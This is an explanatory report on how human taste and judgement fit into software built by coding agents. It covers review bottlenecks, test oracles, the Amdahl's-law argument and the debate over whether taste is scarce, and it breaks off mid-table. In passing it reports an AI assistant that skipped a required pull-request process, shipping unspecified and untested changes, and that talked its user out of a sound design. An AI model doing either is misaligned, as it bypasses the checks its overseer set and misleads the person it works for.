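# Human taste in software made with AI: tools that assist judgement and tools that replace it

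## What people decide when AI agents write the software

Making software means deciding what a program should do, writing the code, checking it and releasing it to users. Coding agents now write much of the code. These are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little or no instruction in between. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning work with these systems, describes a coding agent as a language model and a harness, the software around the model that lets it search a project's files, edit them, run tools and stay on a long task. Earlier assistants mostly finished a line of code or answered a question, and a programmer fitted the pieces together. Agents now do that too, and programmers and designers argue about which decisions should stay with people, and whether software tools should make decisions or help people make them.

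Much of this work passes through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that somebody normally reviews before they join the main version. On GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers store and share code, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million such requests that month, roughly six times the March number. The percentage covers only first drafts, so it doesn't show how much people then rewrote or rejected.

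The best data on who decides what comes from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. A model read about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done), and the agent made the rest. People made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic sells the tool it studied and used a model to classify the decisions. The sample also leaves out runs with no person in the conversation, where people presumably decide least.

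Developers first decide whether to use an agent at all. Among those in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% worked alone when doing so would be faster or easier, and 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. They also decide what to build. Developers quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they would rather settle a design at the start than repair code afterwards. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), however, cites Tang and colleagues, who analysed 11,579 sessions and found that developers rarely specify a task at the outset and instead refine the request as they go. Both may be true, since developers who plan carefully may also be more likely to talk to researchers about planning.

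Cutting and keeping take up more of the work than one might expect. The same paper cites Baumann and colleagues, who followed 6,000 sessions and found that only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final saved version. (That doesn't tell us who threw the rest away. Agents rewrite their own code too.)

Finally, people decide whether the result is right and when to ship it, and they are struggling to keep up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, paid for the survey. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the high price of engineering time used to filter out ideas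 before anybody wrote code, and that review is now the only filter left. His claim is plausible, though it also helps sell his company's product.

### Running, meeting the specification, being good

Suppose a small clinic with two doctors, one receptionist and many older patients wants a web page for booking appointments. The manager describes the page in a paragraph, and overnight a coding agent produces six versions, of which the clinic needs one. All six pass the tests: a patient can pick a free slot, no two patients can take the same slot, and a confirmation goes out by email. The first version makes the patient create an account first. The second opens on a calendar of the whole month, and the third offers only the next three free times. The fourth asks for the reason for the visit before it shows any times, the fifth puts the clinic's phone number above everything else, and the sixth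 handles the booking as a chat.

People say that each version "works", which can mean at least three things. The first is that the page loads and the buttons respond. The second is that it meets the specification set by the manager's paragraph and the tests. The third is that it is good, which for this clinic means that these patients and this receptionist are better off with it than with any of the other five versions. The tests provide evidence for the first two claims but little evidence for the third.

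Software researchers have started to measure the difference between code that works and code that a project would accept. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguish correct code from good code, and ask whether the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into it, would accept each change. *SWE-Gate* (2026) provides two solutions for each of a set of real repairs. Both pass the functional tests, but one breaks a further requirement that reviewers had set. Some of what reviewers want is unwritten. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the examples of reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions, and writing tests that would catch a bug. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that current models follow a detailed specification very well but still have trouble with what the user leaves unstated.

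METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 changes by AI agents without telling them who or what had written each one (METR, 2026). The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem, so passing the tests did not guarantee that a change met even the specification. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the result should not be read as a measure of today's agents. The study also found that experienced people who know a project well disagree about what is good enough for it, a result that does not depend on how good the agents were. METR had included 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers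 accepted only 68% of them.

A specification can also be wrong. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading program that Weber built with an AI assistant, writing no code by hand. On the third day she had a report for students that matched its specification and passed its tests. It showed a checkbox for each grading criterion, but the students needed feedback they could read. Engineers call the check against the specification *verification* and the check against the actual need *validation*. Neither check resolves the clinic's difficulty, since all six pages might serve a real need and somebody still has to rank one above the rest.

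### Who can say that a result is right

Testing researchers have long called part of this difficulty the *oracle problem*, the problem of finding something or someone that can determine the right result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides every test into an input, the program, the output and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides that the output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A calendar is enough for leap years, but there may be no usable oracle for compilers, simulators or search engines. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) notes that testers often call such programs "untestable".

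*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) summarises a survey by Barr and colleagues that sorts the possible answers. A specified oracle comes from a written statement of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from other evidence, such as how the program behaved before. An implicit oracle needs no statement, because a crash is wrong in any program. Where none of these exists, a person has to judge. The clinic's rule against double booking is a specified oracle, but to find out whether a nervous patient of seventy-eight can use the calendar, the clinic has to watch her try it.

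Oracles also fail, and agents make those failures more harmful. *TinyMonOS* (2026) documents an operating system and its compiler, both written entirely by AI. Twelve of the defects were in the checks. In one case, the test program had no expected result for a test and silently skipped it. A false pass does the most harm, because the agent trusts it and carries on. Weber and colleagues had four features that passed every test and then failed in use. The tests for one of them used a stand-in for the language model, so they missed the empty output that the real model produced.

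All this assumes that there is one right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls that assumption unreasonable, because software engineering is partly a social process and one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. The paper's practical solution is to let the person (or machine) proposing a change decide. That doesn't work as easily for the clinic, where the doctors would like to know the reason for a visit in advance, the receptionist wants fewer phone calls, and the patients mostly want to be done quickly.

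One obstacle to asking everyone what they want and writing it down is what philosophers call tacit knowledge. Weber and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line that "we know more than we can tell". His standard example was that people recognise a friend's face in a crowd at once but cannot say which features they recognised it by. Weber's checkboxes were a small example. She was the developer, the teacher and the user, yet she discovered what the report should contain only when she saw the wrong one on her screen. A new version took minutes, so building something and reacting to it took her less effort than working out the requirement beforehand. The clinic's manager can do the same with six pages, though she is at a disadvantage because she is not one of the patients.

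Polanyi's point implies that a list of written criteria will probably miss some of what a good judge responds to. A machine might still learn what people cannot put into words. Being unable to explain a choice also does not make it a good one, since it may rest on long experience or on habit, and the two can feel the same to the person choosing.

### Taste and editorial judgement

From here on, *taste* means the ability to tell which of several working options is better before results show it. It doesn't take taste to notice that a page crashes, or to pick the better version after a year of booking records. *Editorial judgement* means using taste to decide what to build, which version to choose, what to reject or cut, and when to stop.

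This is close to how many programmers now talk. *Taste in software*, an undated blog post, describes the skill as choosing one of ten plausible outputs and knowing what to leave out. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, divides the work a little differently, into taste (what is good), judgement (which problems are worth solving) and execution, which he expects agents to take over completely. This report counts his "judgement" as editorial judgement, because picking the problem is also a choice among things one could build.

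"Taste" can also mean personal preference, which causes confusion. The anonymous essay *A Software Developer's Taste* treats taste as a way to build an aesthetic, a point of view, and suggests that programmers who praise each other's taste mean craftsmanship. Taste in the sense defined above is worth arguing about because it can be mistaken, whereas the manager can't be wrong about simply liking blue. The essay also objects that the word sorts developers into good and bad, and defining it doesn't solve that problem.

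In the other use, taste means a talent for knowing what will sell. People easily confuse the two uses when investors join the discussion, including Paul Graham, who thinks taste will matter more in an age of AI. But sales also depend on price, timing and who already has the customers. The clinic shows the difference, because its patients come for the doctors and will put up with whatever booking page they find.

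The word "results" is the weak point in the definition. For the clinic, these might be missed appointments, abandoned bookings and calls to reception over the following months, and the doctors and the receptionist may weigh them differently. Unless the clinic tests several pages at once, it will only see the results of the page it chose, so a person can have a reputation for taste for years without anyone testing it.

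### Tools that assist and tools that replace

An *assisting tool* gives a person input, such as alternatives, objections or warnings, and leaves the choice to them. A *replacing tool* makes the choice itself, using a rule, a score or another model's verdict. To classify a tool, one can ask who produces the options, who ranks them, and who can stop or ship the work.

Weber and colleagues' grading program clearly assists judgement. A model proposes a score and a reason for each exam answer, and the program records no grade until the teacher accepts or overrides the proposal. Two recent additions to GitHub's Copilot, a family of AI coding tools, are harder to classify. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Copilot's automations can learn from their results and propose changes, which developers then approve. Copilot Fusion automatically picks the AI model, or mix of models, for each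 step of a coding task. Many people had been making that choice by hand, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 73% of developers matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Fusion therefore replaces one human decision, though a developer may still refuse the finished work. The software factory goes furthest in replacing judgement, because people write only the specifications and agents write, check and ship code that no person reads.

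| Tool | Who produces the candidates | Who ranks them | Who can stop or ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grader (Weber and colleagues) | A model, one score per answer | The teacher | The teacher |
| Copilot automations (Constantin) | The automation | The developer, by approving or refusing | The developer |
| Copilot Fusion, choice of model (Constantin) | GitHub, which supplies the models | Fusion | Fusion for each step; the developer for the finished work |
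| Software factory | Agents | Agents, against a specification | Agents, under rules that people set |

Many tools fall between the two definitions, and the clinic's manager could easily end up with one. A tool assists her if it shows her the six pages two at a time with a note on how they differ, and it replaces her if a second model scores all six and publishes the winner. In a tool between the two, the second model scores all six, drops four, and lets her pick from the remaining two. She makes the final choice and can refuse both, but the model has done most of the ranking, and she may never learn that it dropped a version with the phone number at the top.

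The power to stop an agent can also have little effect in practice. *Taste in software* cites Anthropic's engineering blog, which reported that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. In Weber's project, the assistant was supposed to send every change through a pull request, but at first nothing enforced this. One day it skipped this step, and only five of that day's 39 code changes had the written specification her process required. The next day she blocked the assistant from changing the main version of the code directly.

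## The case that human judgement is now the scarce input

The argument that human judgement has become more valuable comes mostly from economics. In full it has four steps:

1. Coding agents have made code cheap to produce.
2. When one input becomes cheap, people use more of it, and whatever they have to combine with it becomes more valuable.
3. Deciding what to make and checking the result have not become cheap to the same degree.
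4. So deciding and checking now limit how much good software people can make.

Economists call inputs that people use together complements. If flour became nearly free, people would bake more bread and ovens would be worth more. Schieferdecker (2026) applies this idea to software in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, arguing that as code gets cheaper, the relative shortage moves to whatever people need to select, evaluate and safely use it. Human judgement is only one item on her list, which also includes reliable data, computing power, energy and security skills.

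The second step also depends on demand. If companies wanted no more software than before, they could make the same amount with fewer people, and good judges would be no scarcer. Schieferdecker thinks cheaper production may well lead to much more software, including programs for small or temporary needs that nobody would have paid for in the past, but she leaves open how large this effect will be.

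### The arithmetic

Weber and colleagues support the third and fourth steps with Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for computers with several processors. According to the law, speeding up one part of a job saves time only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If the part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

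Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 for coding and 40 for deciding and checking. An agent that codes ten times faster cuts coding to 6 hours and the whole project to 46. Deciding and checking still take 40 hours, but their share of the work rises from 40% to 87%. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 40 hours, so faster coding alone can speed it up by at most 2.5 times.

| Change | Coding hours | Deciding and checking hours | Total | Judgement's share | Overall speed-up |
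|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 1 |
| Coding twice as fast | 30 | 40 | 70 | 57% | 1.4 |
| Coding ten times as fast | 6 | 40 | 46 | 87% | 2.2 |
| Free coding | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Coding ten times as fast, judgement twice as fast | 6 | 20 | 26 | 77% | 3.8 |

The last row explains much of the interest in tools that assist or replace judgement. Once coding is ten times faster, eliminating the remaining coding time saves only another six hours, while halving the time spent deciding and checking saves twenty.

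The 60/40 split is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If coding took 20 of the 100 hours, cutting that time to zero would make the project 1.25 times faster. The law also treats the 40 hours as fixed. They may grow, because a team that can make six versions of a page has to look at all of them, or shrink, because people can check less carefully or hand the checking to a machine.

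"Deciding and checking" also covers two kinds of work. Choosing among the clinic's six working pages takes taste, but checking whether one lets two patients book the same slot takes care and technical skill. Most of the data is about checking, even though the public debate has mostly been about choosing. A shortage of people who can check code doesn't show that taste is scarce.

### From Graham's essay to the debate of 2026

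Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued for the importance of taste long before there were coding agents. Graham (2002), in *Taste for Makers*, rejects the view that taste is only personal preference. If it were, everyone's taste would already be perfect and no designer could get better at designing. But designers do get better, and when they look back they find that their old taste was worse, and not just different. (This isn't conclusive. Somebody who had merely followed a change in fashion would probably also look back and think their old taste was worse.)

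Graham's stove example is more convincing because it could be tested. Most stoves have four burners in a square and four dials. Putting the dials in a row looks simple, but the cook then has to work out which dial belongs to which burner, so Graham would arrange the dials in a square too. The essay ends with a recipe for great work, which is "very exacting taste, plus the ability to gratify it." Coding agents give many more people that ability, which leaves taste to distinguish one maker from another.

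Graham drew that conclusion himself in a post in February 2026. Once anybody can make anything, he wrote, the "big differentiator" is the choice of what to make. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed by calling taste "a new core skill". Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, replied that building is now easy and that the hard part is knowing what to build and what not to build. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Have good taste?*, collected these posts for Fortune. (His article says that Graham's 2002 essay claimed taste is not objective, which is nearly the opposite of what Graham argued.)

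Others disagreed at once. Business Insider's *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026) quotes Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, who told his readers that they probably don't have better taste than AI. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, saw nothing uniquely human in taste and expected AI to learn anything it can train on. Both men dispute the third step of the argument, because judgement would stop being scarce if models could supply it. Other critics found the whole idea too vague to be useful.

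The word "taste" soon became a subject in itself. In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Chayka describes noticing it everywhere in Silicon Valley's posts and podcasts before he wrote about it for The New Yorker. In The New York Times' *Is taste the one thing AI can't replace?* (2026), Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, gave one of the more useful definitions, that taste in product design means anticipating what people want. This is close to picking the better option before results show which one it is, and Spiegel thought AI might be able to do it too.

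Hardly anyone in this exchange offered evidence, and some of them had a commercial interest. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, which programmers will find easier to welcome if they believe their most valuable skill is something other than writing code. Still, people at OpenAI also see what happens when a company has almost unlimited code. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of the Codex desktop app, explained why he thinks taste matters more than ever in Lenny's Podcast's *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*. A Chinese summary of the interview, 茄子 (2026), *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘*, gives his reasoning. Companies used to write documents and do research before building anything, because building was expensive. At OpenAI, as many as 90 teams may now be prototyping the same feature at once, and the product team mostly selects and combines their prototypes. By taste he means knowing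 which features belong together, what form an idea should take and what users really need. The figure of 90 sounds like a loose estimate, but he describes a situation in which the ability to choose is scarce, which few others in the debate do.

Will Larson gives a more detailed account from a smaller team. Larson, in *Judgment and creativity are all you need*, compares two large infrastructure projects, each of which he did with about three engineers. At Uber in 2014, the team spent most of its time implementing decisions. At his current company, Imprint, in 2026, it spent almost all of its time designing the approach, reviewing the agents' pull requests, and revising the design when it didn't work. (The second team also had much better infrastructure to build on, so agents can't take all the credit.)

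Larson concludes that agents have solved the problem of time and are easing the problem of attention, though he still loses track when he has more than about five projects going at once. He sees judgement as the biggest constraint in 2026, meaning knowledge of how to build something so that it stays secure, reliable and easy to maintain after a key engineer leaves. He doesn't expect this to last, because he thinks experts will package their judgement as skill files, which are written instructions and examples that agents load for a particular kind of work. Creativity, he thinks, will then be the last constraint.

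### Review queues

In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that agents have reversed this. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when he wrote. Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, an interview with two members of the Codex team, also names code review as the next bottleneck.

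Ronacher's point about queues is that a backlog keeps growing when work arrives faster than people can review it. If a team receives 60 pull requests a week and can review 50, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. By then many of the oldest changes no longer fit the current code, and the people who proposed them may have lost interest. A bigger queue doesn't help, so the team has to accept less work or review it faster. The maintainers of Pi, an open-source coding agent, accept less by automatically closing pull requests from people they don't yet trust. Ronacher can also imagine speeding up review by having machines write and review everything while people "rubber stamp in the morning", but that doesn't appeal to him.

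Ronacher argues that people should stay involved because machines cannot carry responsibility, so somebody has to understand what they ship. This reason would hold even if machines had perfect taste, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Graham's because a person can answer for a choice without having made it. Ronacher also says he was already the bottleneck two years earlier. If so, agents may have exposed a shortage of judgement more than they created one.

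Weber and colleagues cite *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens inside a mid-sized software company when the queue grows. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

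The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether AI caused it.

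These totals can't prove that judgement was the bottleneck. In the 60/40 example, coding only has to become 2.25 times faster to produce an overall gain of 1.5, so a modest speedup in coding would explain the gain as well as slow judgement would. The evidence about review is more direct. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

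Careful human review barely grew. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, which makes that attention look like a scarce input.

But the company's output still doubled. Amdahl's law assumes that somebody has to do the remaining 40 hours of work, and this company did less of it. Any immediate harm was hard to see. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little, or the damage may take longer to appear or take forms that these measures miss, such as outages and tangled code. He and colleagues say only that they found no sudden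 drop in quality. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, since it put no limit on its developers' AI budgets and had many new projects.

How much AI review affects the scarcity argument depends on how good the machine reviewers are. They are fast. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) covers 248,641 pull requests that AI systems both wrote and reviewed. The first AI review typically arrived 1.2 minutes after the pull request when the writer and reviewer were different products, and 4.7 minutes after when they were the same product. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads Codex, calls OpenAI's review models superhuman at finding errors and security problems, according to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese report of another podcast. OpenAI runs an AI security check on every pull request, and the check can block a change without human involvement.

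Sottiaux still wants people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making. If he is right, the third step of the argument still holds for deciding which changes to make but is becoming false for checking them. That would support Graham's version of the claim and weaken the version based on review queues. But Sottiaux sells the product he is praising, and the study of the 2× company didn't measure whether its AI reviewers caught what people would have caught.

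### Two projects with no hand-written code

Weber and colleagues describe in detail how one person used her judgement to build software with AI. Weber, who trained as a software engineer, built the first version of her exam-grading program in three working days and used it to grade a real exam with 27 students and 324 answers. For each feature, she approved a short description with conditions for success, and then a more detailed specification. The AI assistant wrote tests and then code to pass them, and Weber tried the result on real data. She did not read the code line by line. The program had 415 tests after three days, and 804 by July 2026, when it was about 9,000 lines long.

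The authors divide requirements into those people can know in advance and those they discover through use, with many falling in between. On the first day, for example, Weber wrote down that no score should count without the teacher's approval, and this rule became a condition for success and then a test. Her students' need for readable feedback became clear only in use. Now that code is easy to produce, needs like that are easier to discover, which also makes some decisions easier. This effect is missing from the third step of the scarcity argument.

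The work of checking was harder to reduce. In the most serious defect, changes to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred passing tests and an automated check of the interface missed this, and a person found it while using the program. Another defect destroyed data, but only when the language model returned an empty answer. Moving the program to a server caused more problems. For example, a tool removed the dollar signs from a scrambled password, so the server rejected the login. The assistant wrote the configuration files and explained them confidently, but Weber had to work out what had gone wrong. On another occasion, the assistant talked her out of a sound design. The paper concludes that not writing code doesn't remove the need for technical skill. However, Weber mostly supplied diagnosis and engineering judgement, and the student report comes closest to a case of taste.

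*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project in which the expert tried not to check individual changes at all. The expert, a professor of software engineering and co-author of the paper, spent twelve weeks building a system that repairs slides and documents so that people with disabilities can use them. Agents wrote 420,000 lines of product code, and he inspected almost none of it. The project cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for his salary and $2,000 for coding agent subscriptions.

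Whenever the agents failed, he asked whether the failure was a one-off or a sign that the project lacked a rule. If it lacked a rule, he changed the design to prevent the failure or added an automatic check to catch it. At first, for instance, he had a group of agents audit whether each component used only the components it was supposed to. As the program grew, these audits became expensive and inconsistent, and the structure began to decay. He then described the components in a catalogue that ordinary software could read, and ordinary checks gradually replaced the agents' audits. By the end, the project had 577 checks of its own, and its tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times the size of the product.

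Davis and colleagues call this process "governance conversion". A person who turns a judgement into a rule does not have to make that judgement again for every change, so some of the 40 hours saves work later. On this account, the ability to recognise which failures call for a rule remains scarce. Rules also cover only what somebody has thought of. For example, users reported documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning.

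The paper makes several testable predictions. Faster agents should expose structural faults in fewer days, which researchers could measure as the time from a fault's first appearance to its structural fix. As agents speed up, more defects should get past teams that depend on human review, but not past those that depend on automated controls. Teams that turn failures into fixed rules should maintain their speed, while teams that rely on inspection should see the same failures return. When agents are equally capable, results should depend on the judgement of the people in charge and on whether they have the authority to change the rules.

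The 2× company offers an early, imperfect test of the prediction about human review. Its reviewers were overloaded, yet its coarse measures of quality did not worsen. However, it added AI reviewers at the same time, so it wasn't relying on human review alone. The scarcity argument depends most on the final prediction, which the twelve-week project can't test because only one person was in charge. Claude, the model behind the agents, did not suggest such rules at first but began to propose plausible ones as examples accumulated in the code, which is some evidence against the idea that this judgement will stay human.

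### Is judgement scarce or neglected?

Weber's and Davis's projects are single cases in which an author did the work and then helped interpret it. Both used Claude models and began with an empty project, where agents tend to do best. Weber and her assistant built a second application in about two days, with similar results, but a repeat by the same person using the same method doesn't show whether the lessons hold for others. The professor also reported that obsessive use of the tools had hurt his relationships and strained him physically, so his pace is a poor guide to what most people could sustain.

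Weber and colleagues' own reading of their case raises a more interesting problem. They distinguish judgement that is hard to obtain from judgement that is easy to obtain but that nobody asks for, and they say their project suffered mainly from the second. Weber could judge a new version within minutes, yet on the day the assistant skipped her process, it shipped eight interface changes without a test. After she blocked it from skipping the process, 26 of the next 27 code changes came with a test and 22 with a written specification, although her judgement was no better or more plentiful than before.

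The authors regard this as a hard test that their thesis passed, because evaluation limited progress even though it was almost free. But that stretches the meaning of "scarce", because something nearly free that people fail to use is neglected. A company that is short of judgement needs more good judges, tools that make each judge's time go further, or tools that do the judging, whereas a company that neglects the judgement it has needs a process that makes the agent stop and ask. Weber didn't lack judgement, so she didn't need a tool to replace hers.

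Human judgement is more plausibly the scarce input where the builder and the user are different people, as in most companies. Weber and colleagues expect that making code easier to produce will not shorten the wait for somebody else's verdict. The clinic's manager can have six booking pages by morning and then wait days for patients to try them.

The overloaded reviewers at the 2× company may have approved changes without comment because they had no time to read them, or because they had time but trusted the AI review instead. The company could find out by halving some reviewers' queues for a few months. If those reviewers started commenting again, the problem was a lack of time. If they kept approving changes without comment, hiring more reviewers would not help much.

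## The case that taste is a vague, rare or temporary advantage

People who call taste a core skill assume that the word refers to something definite, that they have taste, that machines won't soon have it too, and that it matters more than any other ability. Critics dispute each of these assumptions, and they can be right about one even if they are wrong about the others.

### What the word refers to

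Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, argues that most people who praise taste mean one of two things. Some mean whatever AI can't do yet. When agents could write code but not design a good screen, taste meant design. Now that they can design a screen, taste means knowing which apps people want. If agents learn that too, these people will call something else taste, for as long as a person still has to start any of the work. Others mean a quality that only humans can have. Su sees the same problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for some people always required whatever computers had not yet managed, first chess, then Go, then art.

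If Su is right, no result would count against the claim that taste will stay human, so the claim is a poor basis for planning a career.

People use the word "taste" to mean different things. In *Why We Like Things*, an essay for Asterisk magazine, Nguyen calls it the "catch-all term for what's left" once AI does the rest. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that the word is a misnomer, and that talk of taste comes from anxious industry leaders who have to explain what a programmer's job is once an agent writes the code. In *What tech gets wrong about taste*, Young (2026) argues that taste comes from a "distinctly human drive", and so doubts that AI labs can teach it to machines. According to *当我们谈论品味的时候，到底在谈论什么？* (2026), a Chinese article from Huxiu, even the people who started the debate in February 2026 were talking about different things. Graham meant who sets the direction, Brockman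 meant jobs that shift towards filtering and ranking, and Knecht meant engineering trade-offs, such as whether to drop a feature.

Some believers in taste partly agree with Su. *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?* (Griffith, 2026) describes building a feature that spots subtle mistakes in programmers' code and offers to fix them. The code was simple, and the value lay in decisions such as when a warning helps and when it annoys. Yet Griffith calls "What matters is taste" a tautology. He also suspects that the word's vagueness serves a social purpose by letting insiders decide who belongs, as with the undefined "right stuff" of Tom Wolfe's test pilots.

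One way to answer Su is to define taste so that a person can be found to lack it. *What is "good taste" in software engineering?* (Goedecke, 2025) defines it as the ability to adopt the engineering values that fit the current project, such as speed, readability or resilience to failure. An engineer who makes an internal dashboard so reliable that no junior colleague can understand it has bad taste, though the same habits might suit hospital software. Goedecke's test is whether, across several kinds of project, projects succeed when the engineer agrees with their design and struggle when the engineer disagrees. An engineer can fail this test, but it is slow to apply because a career includes a limited number of projects, and projects fail for many other reasons.

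A/B tests are quicker. A company shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, chosen at random, and counts how many buy or sign up. Somebody with taste in web pages should be able to pick the winner beforehand. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this with fifteen people who had each run A/B tests for at least two years. They looked at 50 pairs of pages from real tests with statistically significant results. The original page had won half of these tests. Dooskin left out answers from anyone who recognised the test.

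The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time. Their confident answers were no better, at 49.3%, and a majority vote of all fifteen got 24 of the 50 right. Dooskin reports the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Here, κ was (0.485 − 0.5) / 0.5, or −0.03. But κ between pairs of practitioners averaged 0.53, which means that two of them picked the same page roughly three times in four. Their opinions overlapped so much that fifteen people provided about as much information as two independent ones. These experts were wrong half the time despite their agreement, which people often treat as a sign of taste.

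Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells predictions of A/B tests and so benefits if human experts look weak. With only 50 pairs, the practitioners' true score could also be somewhat above or below chance. But the study does answer Su's first objection. It treats taste as a prediction about which option will do better, so a person or a machine can be tested on it. The objection still applies to most of what people have posted about taste, since few of them say what would prove them wrong.

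### How many people have it

Su's second objection grants that taste exists, in the sense Steve Jobs meant when he said that Microsoft had none. *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* (Moussa, 2026) quotes the remark from a 1996 documentary, in which Jobs complained that Microsoft lacked original ideas and brought little culture into its products. Su agrees that anyone with Jobs's taste will become more valuable as AI removes the steps between an idea and a product. But he writes that the product managers he has worked with who wore turtlenecks like Jobs all believed they were another Jobs, and none of them was, though many were talented. So for most people the relevant comparison is between AI and an ordinary product manager, or even a very good one.

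Su says experience shows that almost nobody has this kind of taste, but he mostly offers anecdotes. Dooskin cites better evidence from a survey by Ronny Kohavi, who worked on A/B testing at Microsoft, in which more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight real tests. Kohavi offered a prize for six correct answers, but nobody won it, and the average was 2.3. If they could answer "A", "B" or "about the same", as audiences do in Kohavi's talks, guessing would have averaged 2.7. According to slides by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), of the ideas that Microsoft teams believed in enough to build and test, about a third had a clear positive effect, a third had no clear effect, and a third did harm.

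These numbers are consistent with Su's view, but they would also be consistent with nobody, including Jobs, being able to predict such results. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the same few people keep scoring well. Also, most A/B tests compare fairly small changes, while Jobs's admirers credit him with larger decisions, such as which products to make.

The rarity of good taste is consistent with the argument that taste is scarce, but it makes that argument less reassuring. A product manager who reads that taste is becoming more valuable and concludes that her job is safe has assumed that she is one of the few people who have it. If AI chooses as well as a typical product manager, typical taste will lose most of its market value, though exceptional taste may gain value because one person who has it can now direct many agents.

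Even exceptional taste may achieve less with AI than it did for Jobs. Lemmer-Webber, in *But where does taste come from?* (2026), points out that Jobs and the music producer Rick Rubin chose among the work of exceptional people, whereas the outputs of a language model are averages. The taste of the person choosing among them has to make up the difference, and she thinks people can develop that taste only by spending a lot of time working without generative AI.

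If people can learn taste, though, it need not stay rare. Nguyen describes how nineteenth-century Britain, worried that French goods dominated the luxury market, set up public design schools and museums to improve the nation's taste. Josef Albers, who taught at the Bauhaus and later in America, rejected the idea that artistic talent is inborn and had students critique each other's work. But Dooskin's practitioners still did no better than chance after years in a job where people regularly learn from tests whether they were right.

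### How long it lasts

Su compares taste with prompt engineering, the skill of wording instructions to a model, which journalists recently called the profession of the future. They correctly predicted that programmers would write more prompts, but they didn't foresee that models would soon handle badly written ones.

Shrivu Shankar makes a fuller version of this argument in *Taste Is Not a Moat*. He used to design systems himself and leave the coding to AI. Within months, he was leaving more and more of the design to the model because it was right more often than not. He then lists fields where people had thought human judgement was safe.

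| Field | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI completed code but couldn't design systems | Making software by describing it to an AI became mainstream; most US developers now use AI coding tools daily |
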